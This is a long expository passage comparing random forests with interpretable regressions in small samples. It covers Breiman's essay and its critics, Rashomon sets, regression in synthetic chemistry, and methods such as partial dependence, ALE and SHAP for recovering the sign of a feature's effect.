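Suppose the forest alone was right about 14 patients and the regression alone was right about six. If the models were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. With nine and one, it would be about 2%. Missing data add to the uncertainty, because 16 patients have no albumin measurement, 67 have no result for another blood test, and Breiman did not explain how he dealt with the gaps.

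His other comparisons provide little evidence about how forests compare with regressions in small samples. On five data sets of 214 to 768 cases, he compared forests only with single trees. Forests also came first in a ranking that included linear methods, but the smallest training set had 2,000 cases. Couronné, Probst and Boulesteix (2018), in *Random forest versus logistic regression*, later compared the two methods on 243 data sets.

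Breiman's warning about inaccurate models needs less evidence than his claim about accurate ones. A model that barely beats the baseline has learned little, so it is weak evidence about which features matter. This applies to forests too, including the back-pain forest that may have predicted no better than guessing. But high accuracy does not settle which features matter. Ascites and albumin gave the forest the same error, so accuracy could not show whether one mattered more, which is an example of the Rashomon effect that Breiman himself described.

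### Flexible shapes and many features

Breiman also valued forests because the researcher doesn't have to choose the form of the relationship in advance. A forest can fit a U-shaped relationship, for example, without a squared term.

The same goes for interactions. In the 1970s, Breiman worked on a project to predict ozone levels in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. The researchers ran large linear regressions, selected some of the variables, added their squares and products, and selected again. The final model still gave too many false alarms. A tree can find an interaction without this work, because each split applies only to the cases that earlier splits sent there. For example, it might split on albumin only among patients with ascites. A regression on the hepatitis data would need 171 extra terms to include every pair of features, which is more terms than there are patients.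 A forest still needs enough cases to detect an interaction reliably, though. The hepatitis data include 32 deaths, so a group formed by two or three splits may contain very few of them.

Forests, unlike ordinary regressions, can also handle more features than cases. Breiman fitted a forest to measurements of 4,682 genes in 81 lymphoma samples from three classes, without selecting genes beforehand. He reported low error but gave no figure, and said the importance scores were consistent with those from other algorithmic methods. But agreement between algorithms does not prove that they found the right genes.

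### The replies to the essay

In a reply printed with Breiman's essay, David Cox disagreed with its main argument. He preferred to start with a scientific question and use a model whose main parameters each have a clear meaning in the subject, rather than choose a model mainly by how well it fits. He accepted that a black box can be better for some forecasts, such as those of floods in real time. But scientists often want predictions under new conditions, such as how many people would get cancer if doctors used X-rays 10% less, and these are more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. He also suspected that poor data and study design limit conclusions more often than poor analysis does.

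Breiman conceded a good deal about small samples in his rejoinder to Cox. His essay's abstract recommends algorithmic models as more accurate and informative on "smaller data sets", but in the rejoinder he had "no doubt" that Cox could build an illuminating model from a fairly small sample with a handful of features. He also agreed that simple models can give a qualitative understanding when there are too few data to settle a question. He still wanted researchers to test their predictions. One analysis in a book by Cox and Nanny Wermuth used linear regressions on 68 diabetes patients and seven features, and reported an R-squared of 0.34 but no estimate of accuracy on new patients.

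Efron warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because it is easy to choose favourable examples or put less effort into the older method. The hepatitis comparison is open to this objection, since the forest's main competitor was a regression on all 19 features. Efron also thought prediction alone is rarely enough. Gregory wanted to understand the medical basis of hepatitis as well as predict who would die.

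Efron asked in what sense a feature is "important", and he returned to the question in 2020 by removing highly ranked genes from a data set. Breiman agreed that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition. He noted that deleting one of two highly correlated features may not affect accuracy, although his permutation score identifies both as important.

Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair, Isaac, largely agreed with Breiman but doubted that anyone can measure importance. He argued that if a feature is important in one accurate model, somebody can build an equally accurate model without it. He also described a logistic regression with 162 coefficients that slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Only one coefficient was statistically significant, so a regression can predict well even if its individual coefficients are too uncertain to interpret.

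### Assessments twenty years later

Hooker and Mentch (2021), in *Bridging Breiman's Brook*, write that a simplistic summary of the outcome would be "Breiman won", since statisticians now routinely use algorithmic methods and report accuracy on new data. But they think later research on forests has exposed the limits of putting prediction first. They advise against the permutation score Breiman used, because shuffling one of two correlated features can create cases unlike any in the data, and correlated features tend to get inflated scores. This criticism applies to his main example, in which ascites and albumin were highly correlated. The forests he fitted to each feature alone are better evidence that both predict death.

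They also report that adding pure noise features can make a forest more accurate, particularly when the data are already noisy. A feature can therefore improve predictions without having any real connection to the outcome.

In their own example, Hooker and Mentch used 25,727 observations by birdwatchers to test whether temperature affects the autumn migration of tree swallows. Temperature follows the calendar closely, so shuffling it would create unrealistically warm days in December. They therefore replaced temperature with each day's difference from the average for that date and place. They then shuffled these differences, refitted the model and tested whether its predictions changed. They found strong evidence of an effect at four of six wildlife refuges. The test relied on knowledge of the seasons as well as an accurate model, and it did not give the direction of the effect.

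Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, largely sides with Cox and Efron. Cross-validation assumes that new cases are statistically equivalent to the test data. Kass considers this reasonable in many business settings but "staggeringly strange" in most of science, where lasting results are those that researchers confirm in a variety of related situations. The forest's 12.3% error is an estimate for patients like the 155 in Breiman's data. A stronger test would be whether ascites and albumin predict death in the same direction at other hospitals.

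## The case for an interpretable model with signed coefficients

Researchers who favour interpretable models choose one whose own form shows how each feature relates to the outcome. When they have few cases, they usually choose a regression with a handful of coefficients.

One line of regression output, such as the earlier coefficient of −1.5 for weekly hours of exercise and its confidence interval, gives the association's direction, its size in symptom points per hour, and its uncertainty.

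An expert can also disagree with a sign. Suppose a clinician expects patients who exercise more to have milder symptoms, but the coefficient for exercise is +1.5. Somebody may have coded the symptom scale backwards, doctors may have prescribed exercise to the patients with the worst symptoms, or the result may be due to chance. The clinician can look into each possibility. A random forest importance score has no sign, so it would not reveal this conflict.

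In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes this kind of checking in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the models and then reprocessing the data improved performance more, partly because it exposed errors and false assumptions. In her later essay, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin adds that power engineers could comment on the logistic regressions, and that their comments helped her team correct the data. Rudin is describing her own project, and no second team used black-box models for comparison.

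### Rudin's argument about explanations

Rudin argues that any post-hoc explanation of a black box "must be wrong" somewhere. If it matched everything the black box computes, it would be the same model in readable form, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which ones. Rudin was writing mainly about decisions such as bail and medical treatment, but researchers often apply her argument to science.

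An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so a tool that never used race could produce the same pattern. Similarly, if a forest relied on albumin, a simple approximation of it might use ascites instead.

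Her argument is weaker than it first appears when the question is about direction. She accepts that many of these methods compute useful summaries of a model's predictions, but objects to calling those summaries explanations. A researcher who asks whether a forest's predictions rise with exercise needs only an accurate summary, even one that leaves out most of what the forest computes. The summary could still mislead if the direction varies between patients.

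Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin that science has not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth, since scientists deliberately put distortions into their theories and models. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, adds that interpretable models are simplifications too, because a regression approximates nature just as an explanation approximates a forest. Oh would accept either if researchers state its limits and test its implications. But the forest also approximates nature, so explaining it adds a second approximation. That is only worthwhile if the forest is closer to nature than the regression is, so the disagreement depends on which model is more accurate.

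Oh's main example is a study of pancreatic tissue in type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues. Post-hoc methods showed that the best black-box model relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures than on the beta cells that researchers usually emphasise. Klein and colleagues used these results to decide what to measure, such as the distance from the islets (the clusters that contain these cells) to nearby fat cells. They then tested these measurements in linear mixed models that adjusted for age, sex and body mass index. The coefficients of these models provided the evidence for direction, showing that islets were closer to fat cells in people with diabetes.

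In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue for a stricter position, that a reliable model and a faithful explanation, even together, cannot justify a claim about how a phenomenon is structured. The model and explanation can support hypotheses, which need outside evidence. Much the same applies to a regression, because even a perfect reading of the equation reveals only what the equation contains.

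### Why a simple model may be as accurate

Rudin also writes that when the data are a table of meaningful features, complex methods such as forests often perform no better than logistic regressions or short lists of rules. Her theoretical reason starts from Breiman's Rashomon effect, the existence of many models that are nearly equally good. Breiman took the effect as a warning against trusting any one of these models, while Rudin argues that if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

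Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a formal version. They define the Rashomon set as all the models *f* in some class whose training error *L* is within a tolerance *θ* of the lowest:

$$L(f) \le L(\text{best model}) + \theta$$

If the best model misclassifies 12% of cases and the tolerance is two percentage points, every model with an error of up to 14% belongs to the set. The argument then has three steps:

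1. Noise in the outcomes makes complex models generalise badly, which pushes researchers towards simpler classes, where a larger share of the models perform about equally well. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) studies this step.
2. The Rashomon set is therefore large.
3. If simple models lie close enough to all the complex ones, a large set will contain at least one simple model.

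Semenova and colleagues illustrate the last step with 100,000 complex models, treating a random sample of them as the "simple" ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 will almost certainly include a good one, since the chance of missing them all is about 0.99^526, or 0.5%. If only 0.1% are good, the same assurance requires a sample of 5,156.

They call this example artificial because nobody picks simple models at random. Their main guarantee assumes that a simple model is among the best for the whole population, and no sample can confirm that. They show that a large Rashomon set contains a simple model if the measure of error is smooth and every complex model has a simple one close to it. A straight line is not close to a U-shaped curve, so noisy data alone do not guarantee that a linear regression will do well.

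The argument also applies less to problems with little noise, such as recognising a chair in a photograph. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, defends interpretable models in medicine but doubts that very simple ones are feasible there. But he is mostly concerned with diagnosis from images, which is very different from working with a table of ten measurements on 100 patients.

Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms first as a rough check. Similar results may mean that the Rashomon set is large, which would make a simple model more likely to exist. With 100 cases, this is weak evidence, because the margin of error on each accuracy estimate could hide a real difference between the algorithms.

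It can be easier for a simple model to match a forest's accuracy than to imitate its predictions. Because outcomes are noisy, models that make different predictions can be equally accurate. A trained forest's predictions contain no such noise, and a simple model that imitates them has to reproduce all their irregularities. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that explaining an already chosen model generally involves a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, while fitting noisy outcomes directly does not.

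If many models fit about equally well, several simple ones may be among them, with different features or even opposite signs for the same feature. One regression's accuracy therefore does not show that its signs are right. In her 2025 essay, Rudin avoids drawing causal conclusions from any single model. To measure importance, she recommends finding many good models on many bootstrap samples and examining the full distribution of their importance scores. To estimate a feature's effect, she prefers to match each case with nearly identical cases that have a different value of that feature, and then compare outcomes. The estimated effect has a sign, but with 100 patients and a dozen features, there may be few close matches.

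### Linear regression with tens of reactions

Organic chemists often have very little data, because each measurement can require preparing another catalyst or starting material. In *Applying statistical modeling strategies to sparse datasets in synthetic chemistry*, Haas, Kalyani and Sigman (2025) call a data set small if it has fewer than 50 measurements. Their group and others often use linear regression for data sets of this size.

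One common outcome is selectivity, which is how strongly a reaction favours one product over another. Chemists can convert the ratio of the products into the difference in energy between the two competing pathways:

$$\Delta\Delta G^{\ddagger} = RT \ln(\text{ratio of products})$$

Here *R* is the gas constant and *T* is the temperature. At 25 °C, a ratio of 99 to 1 corresponds to about 2.7 kilocalories per mole, and equal amounts correspond to zero. Such energies often change roughly in proportion to molecular properties, which is a chemical reason to try a linear model.

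The features are numerical descriptors of the molecules. Steric descriptors measure size and shape, and electronic descriptors measure how the electrons are distributed. Chemists typically proceed as follows:

1. Calculate the descriptors and put them on a common scale, so that the sizes of the coefficients are comparable.
2. Set aside some reactions for testing or, if there are very few, leave out one at a time.
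3. Add descriptors to the regression one by one, keeping the models with the smallest squared errors.
4. Reject a model that predicts the left-out reactions much worse than the others.
5. Compare the signs and sizes of the coefficients with what is known about the mechanism.

Haas and colleagues consider eight to ten data points per parameter reasonable, so 40 reactions would support four or five parameters. Breiman's full regression on the hepatitis data had fewer than two deaths per coefficient.

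One example shows how the sign of a coefficient can suggest a hypothesis. Chemists tested 20 ligands, molecules that attach to a metal catalyst and change its behaviour, in a reaction that can add a group at either of two positions on a ring, C2 or C6. The ligands bind to the metal, rhodium, through two phosphorus atoms, and the angle between the two bonds is called the bite angle. A logistic regression with the bite angle as its only descriptor showed that small angles favoured C2, so the coefficient is negative when C2 is coded as 1. This suggests that the geometry around the metal controls where the group is added, and a chemist could test the idea by trying a ligand with a smaller angle.

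When a regression has several descriptors, each coefficient can point to a different part of the mechanism. Haas and colleagues describe a regression with four ligand descriptors for a palladium-catalysed reaction that can either keep or invert the three-dimensional arrangement of its starting material. They connect the electronic descriptors with the choice between these two pathways, and the steric descriptors with the extent of a competing side reaction. In a model of selectivity, a negative coefficient for ligand size would suggest that crowding hinders the favoured pathway. A chemist could test this by calculating the energies of both pathways for one bulky ligand.

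A single regression line can mislead if the mechanism changes within the data. In a set of nickel-catalysed reactions with 90 ligands, the important descriptor was the share of space around the metal that the ligand fills. Below about 32%, two ligands attached to each nickel atom and yields could be high, while above that only one attached. A decision tree with one split captured this threshold. When a threshold separates two mechanisms, chemists may fit a regression only to the reactions on one side.

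Haas and colleagues are wary of using forests and other flexible methods on small data sets because these methods need more data and overfit easily. The forest they cite as an example used 4,608 reactions. Their advice comes from experience and case studies, not from a systematic comparison of forests and regressions on the same small data sets. They also say they sometimes accept a slightly less accurate model because it is easier to interpret, a choice Breiman would have opposed.

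The main weakness of the procedure is the search for descriptors. There are about 3.9 million ways to choose four descriptors from 100, and with 40 reactions some of them will fit well by chance. The rule of eight to ten data points per parameter applies only to the coefficients in the final equation, not to the candidates the chemist tried. Haas and colleagues warn that too many candidates can produce spurious correlations. A chemist can usually think of a mechanism to explain either sign of a coefficient, so a plausible mechanism is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about a new ligand.

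### When a straight line is too rigid

A linear regression can fit a curve if the researcher transforms a feature first. Allen and Tkatchenko (2022), in *Constructing Effective Machine Learning Models for the Sciences*, give the example of life satisfaction, which rises more linearly with the logarithm of income than with income itself. The sign of the coefficient still gives the direction of the relationship. Yes-or-no features have no curve to fit, so with them a flexible model can improve on a linear one only by finding interactions.

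Small samples also limit what flexible models can learn. In a simulation by Allen and Tkatchenko, the true relationship was curved and included an interaction, but a flexible model predicted better than a straight line only with enough data. They also give the example of categorical features with ten equally common values each, where a particular combination of values for two features occurs in 1% of cases, or about one case in a sample of 100.

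Rudin nevertheless thinks that linear models are often too simple. The risk of reoffending, for instance, falls with age and then levels off. She prefers generalised additive models, which replace each coefficient with a curve:

$$\text{predicted } y = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

The software usually penalises bends, so a curve stays nearly straight unless the data clearly support a bend. A plot of each curve shows where the prediction rises and falls. For discomfort and room temperature, it would show a fall followed by a rise, which a single coefficient would miss. A curve may use three or four parameters where a line uses one, so by the chemists' rule of thumb, 100 cases would support only about three such curves. The model also misses interactions unless the researcher adds them.

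An explainable boosting machine builds the same kind of sum from many small trees. It takes one feature at a time, fits a small tree to the remaining errors, and adds a fraction of that tree's predictions to the feature's curve. After many rounds, each feature has a stepped curve, and the software can add a few interactions between pairs of features. With few cases, a step may depend on one or two patients, so the model probably needs at least several hundred cases before the smaller rises and falls in its curves are reliable.

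Additive models can be very accurate. One won a prize in a 2018 credit-scoring competition where entrants were supposed to build a black box and explain it, and Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on those data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning methods on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Average results over benchmarks don't show how well additive models would predict with only 50 patients, where the extra flexibility of a curve may make predictions worse.

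Researchers who already know the direction of a relationship can build it into the model. A monotonic constraint forces predictions never to fall, or never to rise, as a feature increases. This stops the model from following some of the chance patterns in a small sample, but the direction is then an assumption, not a finding. If the outcomes are 7, 5, 3 and 1 as the feature increases, the best-fitting curve that never falls is a flat line at 4. A flat curve may therefore mean that the researcher imposed the wrong direction. Refitting the model without the constraint would help to check for this.

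Other interpretable models look like rules of thumb. Rudin gives a point score for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Prisoners get one point for two or more previous arrests and one for being released between the ages of 18 and 24, and they lose one for being released at 40 or older. The risk is 26.9% at zero points, 50% at one and 73.1% at two, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The score is a logistic regression with whole-number coefficients whose signs are easy to see.

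She also describes a list of three rules for predicting arrest within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict arrest.

Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. On data from one Florida county, the list had similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules show direction only at their thresholds, and each applies only to people whom the earlier rules did not cover. The algorithm chooses the list that minimises

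$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

where *λ* sets how much each extra rule has to improve the fit. With *λ* at 0.01 and 100 cases, a rule that corrects two cases earns its place, even though chance could easily produce such an improvement. Small samples therefore call for a larger *λ* and fewer rules.

### How well people use simple models

The case for interpretable models assumes that people who can see an equation will understand it and notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with about 3,800 people recruited online. Participants predicted New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression that used either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its coefficients.

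People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely, and seeing the coefficients made people worse at spotting and correcting its large errors on unusual apartments. The researchers suggested that the extra information had overloaded them.

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, a study of models for public policy, Bell and colleagues (2022) also found that people could understand black-box models about as well as interpretable ones, contrary to the usual assumption. They too suspected that more information about a model can confuse its users.

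The apartment experiments more directly challenge the claim that experts will catch a wrong sign, because they measured whether people noticed errors. But the participants were not specialists, and the errors were in individual predictions for unusual apartments, not in the sign of a coefficient. A closer test would give one group of clinicians or chemists a regression with one sign reversed, give another group the importance scores from a forest fitted to the same data, and count how many in each group noticed a problem.

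## The case for keeping the forest and adding direction afterwards

Supporters of the third view attribute the missing sign to the importance score rather than to the forest. They keep the forest, which can model curves and interactions, and compute a separate summary that shows direction. Many such summaries exist, and their signs mean different things.

An invented example helps to compare them. Suppose that patients' pain depends on their dose of a painkiller and the severity of their injury. Both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and pain follows the equation:

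$$\text{pain} = -0.2 \times \text{dose} + 1 \times \text{severity} + \text{noise}$$

Patients with worse injuries take more painkillers, and the correlation between dose and severity is 0.8. Among patients with equally severe injuries, each extra unit of dose is associated with 0.2 units less pain. Across all patients, each extra unit is associated with 0.6 units more pain, because patients on higher doses also have more severe injuries, by 0.8 units of severity per unit of dose.

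### The sign of a simple correlation

The quickest way to add direction is to give each feature's importance score the sign of that feature's correlation with the outcome. In *A Notion of Feature Importance by Decorrelation and Detection of Trends*, Gerstorfer, Krieg and Hahn-Klimroth (2023) describe correlation as the typical way to find out how an important feature influences the outcome.

In the example, dose would get a plus sign, which is correct as a description because patients on higher doses do have more pain. But the importance score comes from a forest that also uses severity, while the correlation ignores severity. A reader who sees the two together could easily conclude that the painkiller makes pain worse.

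A correlation can also be zero for an important feature, as with room temperature and discomfort. Correlations are imprecise in small samples. The 95% margin of error for a weak correlation is about 0.2 either way with 100 cases and about 0.4 with 25, so a correlation of 0.1 could easily have the wrong sign by chance. The advantage of taking the sign from the correlation is that it does not depend on the quality of the forest.

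### Partial dependence

A partial dependence plot takes the direction from the forest's predictions:

1. Choose a dose.
2. Give every patient in the data that dose, leave their other features unchanged, and compute the forest's predictions.
3. Average the predictions.
4. Repeat for other doses and join the averages into a curve.

If *f* is the forest and *n* the number of patients, the height of the curve at dose *d* is:

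$$\text{PD}(d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(d,\ \text{other features of patient } i)$$

A forest that had learned the equation exactly would produce a line with a slope of −0.2. A falling curve means the forest predicts less pain, on average, when the dose rises and nothing else changes.

Averaging can hide opposite effects. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced individual conditional expectation plots, which skip step 3 and show a separate curve for each case. A researcher with 100 patients can look at every curve. In the earlier example where *y* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, the partial dependence curve for *x*₁ is flat at zero, but the individual curves rise for half of the cases and fall for the rest.

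Correlated features cause a more serious problem. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, points out that partial dependence then requires predictions far outside the range of the data. In the example, patients whose injuries are two standard deviations worse than average take a dose of 1.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Step 2 might give one of them a dose of −2, six standard deviations below the average for such patients.

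The training data contain no similar patients, so the forest's prediction depends on the order of the splits. If a tree splits on dose first, the altered patient goes down the low-dose branch. The real patients in that branch have mild injuries, so the tree predicts mild pain. The curve may then rise with dose even though the painkiller reduces pain.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley's alternative changes each patient's dose only slightly:

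1. Divide the range of doses into intervals, usually with similar numbers of patients in each.
2. For each patient in an interval, compute the forest's prediction at the interval's upper and lower ends, leaving the other features unchanged, and take the difference.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

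The result is an accumulated local effects (ALE) plot. Its slope in any interval shows how the prediction changes with dose among patients who take about that dose. For the exact equation, the slope is again −0.2. *survex* (2023), an R package for explaining models of survival time, offers both ALE and partial dependence plots and uses partial dependence by default.

Taking differences is essential. Averaging the forest's predictions for patients near each dose would also avoid unrealistic combinations, but the curve would rise by 0.6 per unit because patients on higher doses have worse injuries. Apley calls this an omitted-variable problem. Breiman's curves for ascites and albumin have the same limitation.

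ALE plots need more cases than partial dependence plots. With 100 patients and 20 intervals, each average in step 3 comes from five patients, and step 4 adds up their errors. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) measured the error from computing the curves on a limited number of cases. On simulated data, the error of partial dependence for a feature with interactions fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. With *K* intervals, the error of ALE was closer to *K*/*n* in small samples and approached 1/*n* only as the sample grew. For a feature without interactions, partial dependence had almost none of this error at any sample size, and ALE had almost none once there were at least as many cases as intervals.

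A researcher with few cases can use wider intervals, but these involve larger changes in dose and more extrapolation. A forest's predictions change in steps, so a narrow interval may contain no step, or a large one that depends on two or three patients.

### Adding up changes along each tree's paths

A researcher can also get the direction of each feature's effect on a prediction from the forest's splits. As a case moves down a tree, the mean outcome of its group changes at every split. The researcher assigns each change to the feature used at that split, adds up the changes for each feature, and averages over the trees. The prediction is then the overall mean plus one signed contribution per feature.

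The tree for the U-shaped data shows how to read these signs. The overall mean is 2.5. The case at *x* = −2 goes straight to a leaf with a mean of 4, so its contribution from *x* is +1.5. The case at *x* = 2 first enters a group with a mean of 2, a change of −0.5, and then a leaf with a mean of 4, a change of +2, so its contribution is also +1.5. The two cases in the middle each get −1.5. A positive contribution means that the feature's value puts this case's prediction above the average, not that the prediction rises with the feature. To see whether it rises, a researcher has to compare contributions across cases with different values.

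Gerstorfer and colleagues summarise each feature's splits in a signed score, the absolute transversal rate. This is the share of splits where the mean outcome is higher above the threshold, minus the share where it is lower. The score is +1 if the mean outcome rises at every split and −1 if it falls at every split.

This score counts all splits equally, however few cases they involve. In the researchers' illustrative example, the first split divides eight cases into groups with mean outcomes of 4 below the threshold and 7.5 above it. Two later splits, one on two cases and one on four, go the other way. The score is therefore −1/3, although the outcome is clearly higher above the first threshold. In deep trees, most splits are small ones near the leaves, where chance has the most influence. In a test on 1,000 simulated cases, features unrelated to the outcome also received large trend scores.

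Gerstorfer and colleagues also predicted the length of fish from their weight, height and width. A linear regression gave height a negative coefficient, while the forest scores and the simple correlation were positive. They regard the regression's sign as misleading, but both signs can be right. The correlation is positive because taller fish are longer on the whole. The coefficient compares fish of the same weight and width, and among these a taller fish may well be shorter from head to tail.

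### SHAP values

Contributions along a path depend on the order of the splits, just as impurity importance does when *y* = *x*₁ × *x*₂. SHAP removes this dependence by averaging over all the orders in which the features' values could become known. In each order, a feature's contribution is the change in the expected prediction when its value is added. For two features, there are two orders:

$$\text{SHAP}_1 = \tfrac12\big[v(1) - v(\text{none})\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(1,2) - v(2)\big]$$

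Here *v* is the expected prediction when only the features in brackets are known. In the product example, if both features are +1, *v*(1) and *v*(2) are 0 and *v*(1,2) is 1, so each feature gets ½.

The usual chart is a coloured summary plot, in which each feature has a row and each case is a dot in that row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, and its colour shows whether the feature's value is high or low. If the dots for high doses are on the left and those for low doses on the right, higher doses go with lower contributions to predicted pain. If the relationship is U-shaped, the dots for high and low values are on one side and those for middling values on the other. Gerstorfer and colleagues condense each row into one number, the correlation between the feature and its SHAP values, but this loses the U shape again.

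### Two versions that can disagree about the sign

To compute *v*, the software needs a way to handle features treated as unknown. The marginal version fills them in with values from randomly chosen patients. The conditional version uses values that are likely given the known features. For example, if dose is known to be high, the values it fills in for severity will probably be high too.

The table shows the expected predictions for the painkiller example, where *x*₁ is dose and *x*₂ is severity, assuming that each feature's expected value is 0.8 times the other.

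| Known features | Marginal version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Dose | −0.2*x*₁ | 0.6*x*₁ |
| Severity | *x*₂ | 0.84*x*₂ |
| Both | −0.2*x*₁ + *x*₂ | −0.2*x*₁ + *x*₂ |

In the marginal version, learning the dose changes the expected prediction by −0.2*x*₁ in either order, so this is also the SHAP value. In the conditional version, learning the dose first changes the prediction by 0.6*x*₁, and learning it second changes it by −0.2*x*₁ + 0.16*x*₂. The average is:

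$$\text{conditional SHAP value of dose} = 0.2x_1 + 0.08x_2$$

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general formula for two standardised features with coefficients *b*₁ and *b*₂ and correlation *r*:

$$b_1x_1 + \frac{r}{2}\,(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2)$$

For a patient one standard deviation above average on both features, the marginal SHAP value of dose is −0.2 and the conditional value is +0.28. The two would have opposite signs on a summary plot, even though both describe the same equation.

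The marginal version measures how the model's prediction changes when the dose changes and severity stays the same. The conditional version measures how knowing the dose changes the prediction we expect from the model. A high dose is evidence of a severe injury, so it raises the expected pain and gets a positive sign in the conditional version. A doctor who took this sign as the painkiller's effect would withhold a treatment that works.

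Rozenfeld prefers the marginal version, arguing that the conditional one treats every correlation between features as if one feature caused the other. Even if dose had a coefficient of zero, its conditional SHAP value in this example would be 0.4*x*₁. The marginal version shares a weakness with partial dependence, because it needs predictions for unrealistic combinations, such as Rozenfeld's example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. He considers this a practical problem that better data or models can reduce, but someone with 100 cases may not be able to get better data. He also reports a compromise from earlier work, which uses the marginal version to be "true to the model" and the conditional version to be "true to the data".

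Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, likewise treats the marginal and conditional versions as answers to different questions. One simulation used the prediction rule 2*x*₁ + *x*₃ and a feature *x*₂ that was not in the rule but had a correlation of 0.8 with *x*₁. Across 60 samples of 500 cases each, the importance score for *x*₂ was significantly above zero in every sample with the conditional version, but in only 5% of samples with the marginal version. These scores have no sign, but they show how much the choice of version can matter. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) also warns that marginal and conditional measures often give drastically different results when features are highly correlated.

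Researchers therefore need to say which version they used. According to Gnasso, recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for forests and other tree models, use the marginal version by default. Results from older releases may differ.

Even the marginal sign describes only the forest, and a real forest is not given the equation. When severity is not among the features available at a split, a tree may split on dose instead, and the group with higher doses will have more pain. If this happens at enough splits, the forest's predictions will rise with dose. The marginal SHAP values will then describe the forest correctly but give the wrong direction for the effect of dose on patients.

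SHAP gives each feature one number per case, so it divides any interaction among the features involved and cannot show that the interaction exists. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, suggest checking conditional SHAP by fitting a generalised additive model to the same data. If the additive model is as accurate as the black box, the SHAP values can generally be trusted. If it is less accurate, the explanation may be missing important interactions.

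In a small sample, this check is weak because the accuracy estimates have wide margins of error. If the additive model really is as accurate as the forest, Rudin's case for using it instead is stronger, because its curves already show direction.

### A regression on the forest's predictions

Another option is to fit a linear regression to the forest's predictions and read the signs of its coefficients. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, combine this with SHAP:

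1. Rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value and keep the top few.
2. Standardise these features and the black box's predictions.
3. Regress the predictions, not the observed outcomes, on the features.
4. Report each feature's SHAP importance next to its coefficient and confidence interval, along with how well the regression reproduces the predictions and how stable the coefficients are when the cases are resampled.

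A feature has a clear direction if the confidence interval for its coefficient excludes zero. Kim and colleagues trained a forest to predict house prices in California. The average number of people per household had the second-highest SHAP importance, but its coefficient was −0.028, with an interval from −0.122 to 0.066. The forest's predictions depended heavily on household size but did not clearly rise or fall with it overall.

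To test how far importance and direction can diverge, Kim and colleagues simulated 100 data sets of 2,500 cases each and explained the predictions for 1,200 cases from each set. Two features had linear effects. The others were one with a symmetric curved effect, a pair that affected the outcome only through their interaction, a correlated stand-in for another feature, a mixture of other features, and noise. The researchers used the known equation as the black box instead of fitting a forest, which let them compute exact SHAP values.

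The results were:

- **Correct signs.** The regression gave both straight-line features the right sign in all 100 data sets.
- **No clear direction.** On average, 55.6% of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction.
- **False directions.** Among features with no direction by design, the regression gave a strong one 7.3% of the time, with a standard deviation of 15.4 percentage points between data sets.
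- **Different rankings.** The rank correlation between SHAP importance and the size of the coefficients was only 0.46.

The experiment therefore supports separating importance from direction, but it does not show that SHAP finds the right signs, because the signs came from the regression. The perfect score for straight-line features is unsurprising because the regression had 1,200 cases and the predictions contained no noise or errors from a fitted model.

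In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues did use forests. They took the features of seven real data sets, generated artificial outcomes, and trained a forest on each. They then checked whether the signs obtained from part of the data matched those from a regression on the forest's predictions for all the data. The signs matched 74.7% of the time for the California housing data and between 90.7% and 100% for the other six. This tests whether a subset of cases gives a reliable summary of the forest, but not whether the forest learned the right direction.

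The number of cases in the summary also affects how many features have a clear sign. With real outcomes for concrete strength, all of the top five features had a clear sign when the regression used 300 cases, but on average only 83% did when it used 100. For noise from aircraft wing sections, the share fell from 99% to 84%.

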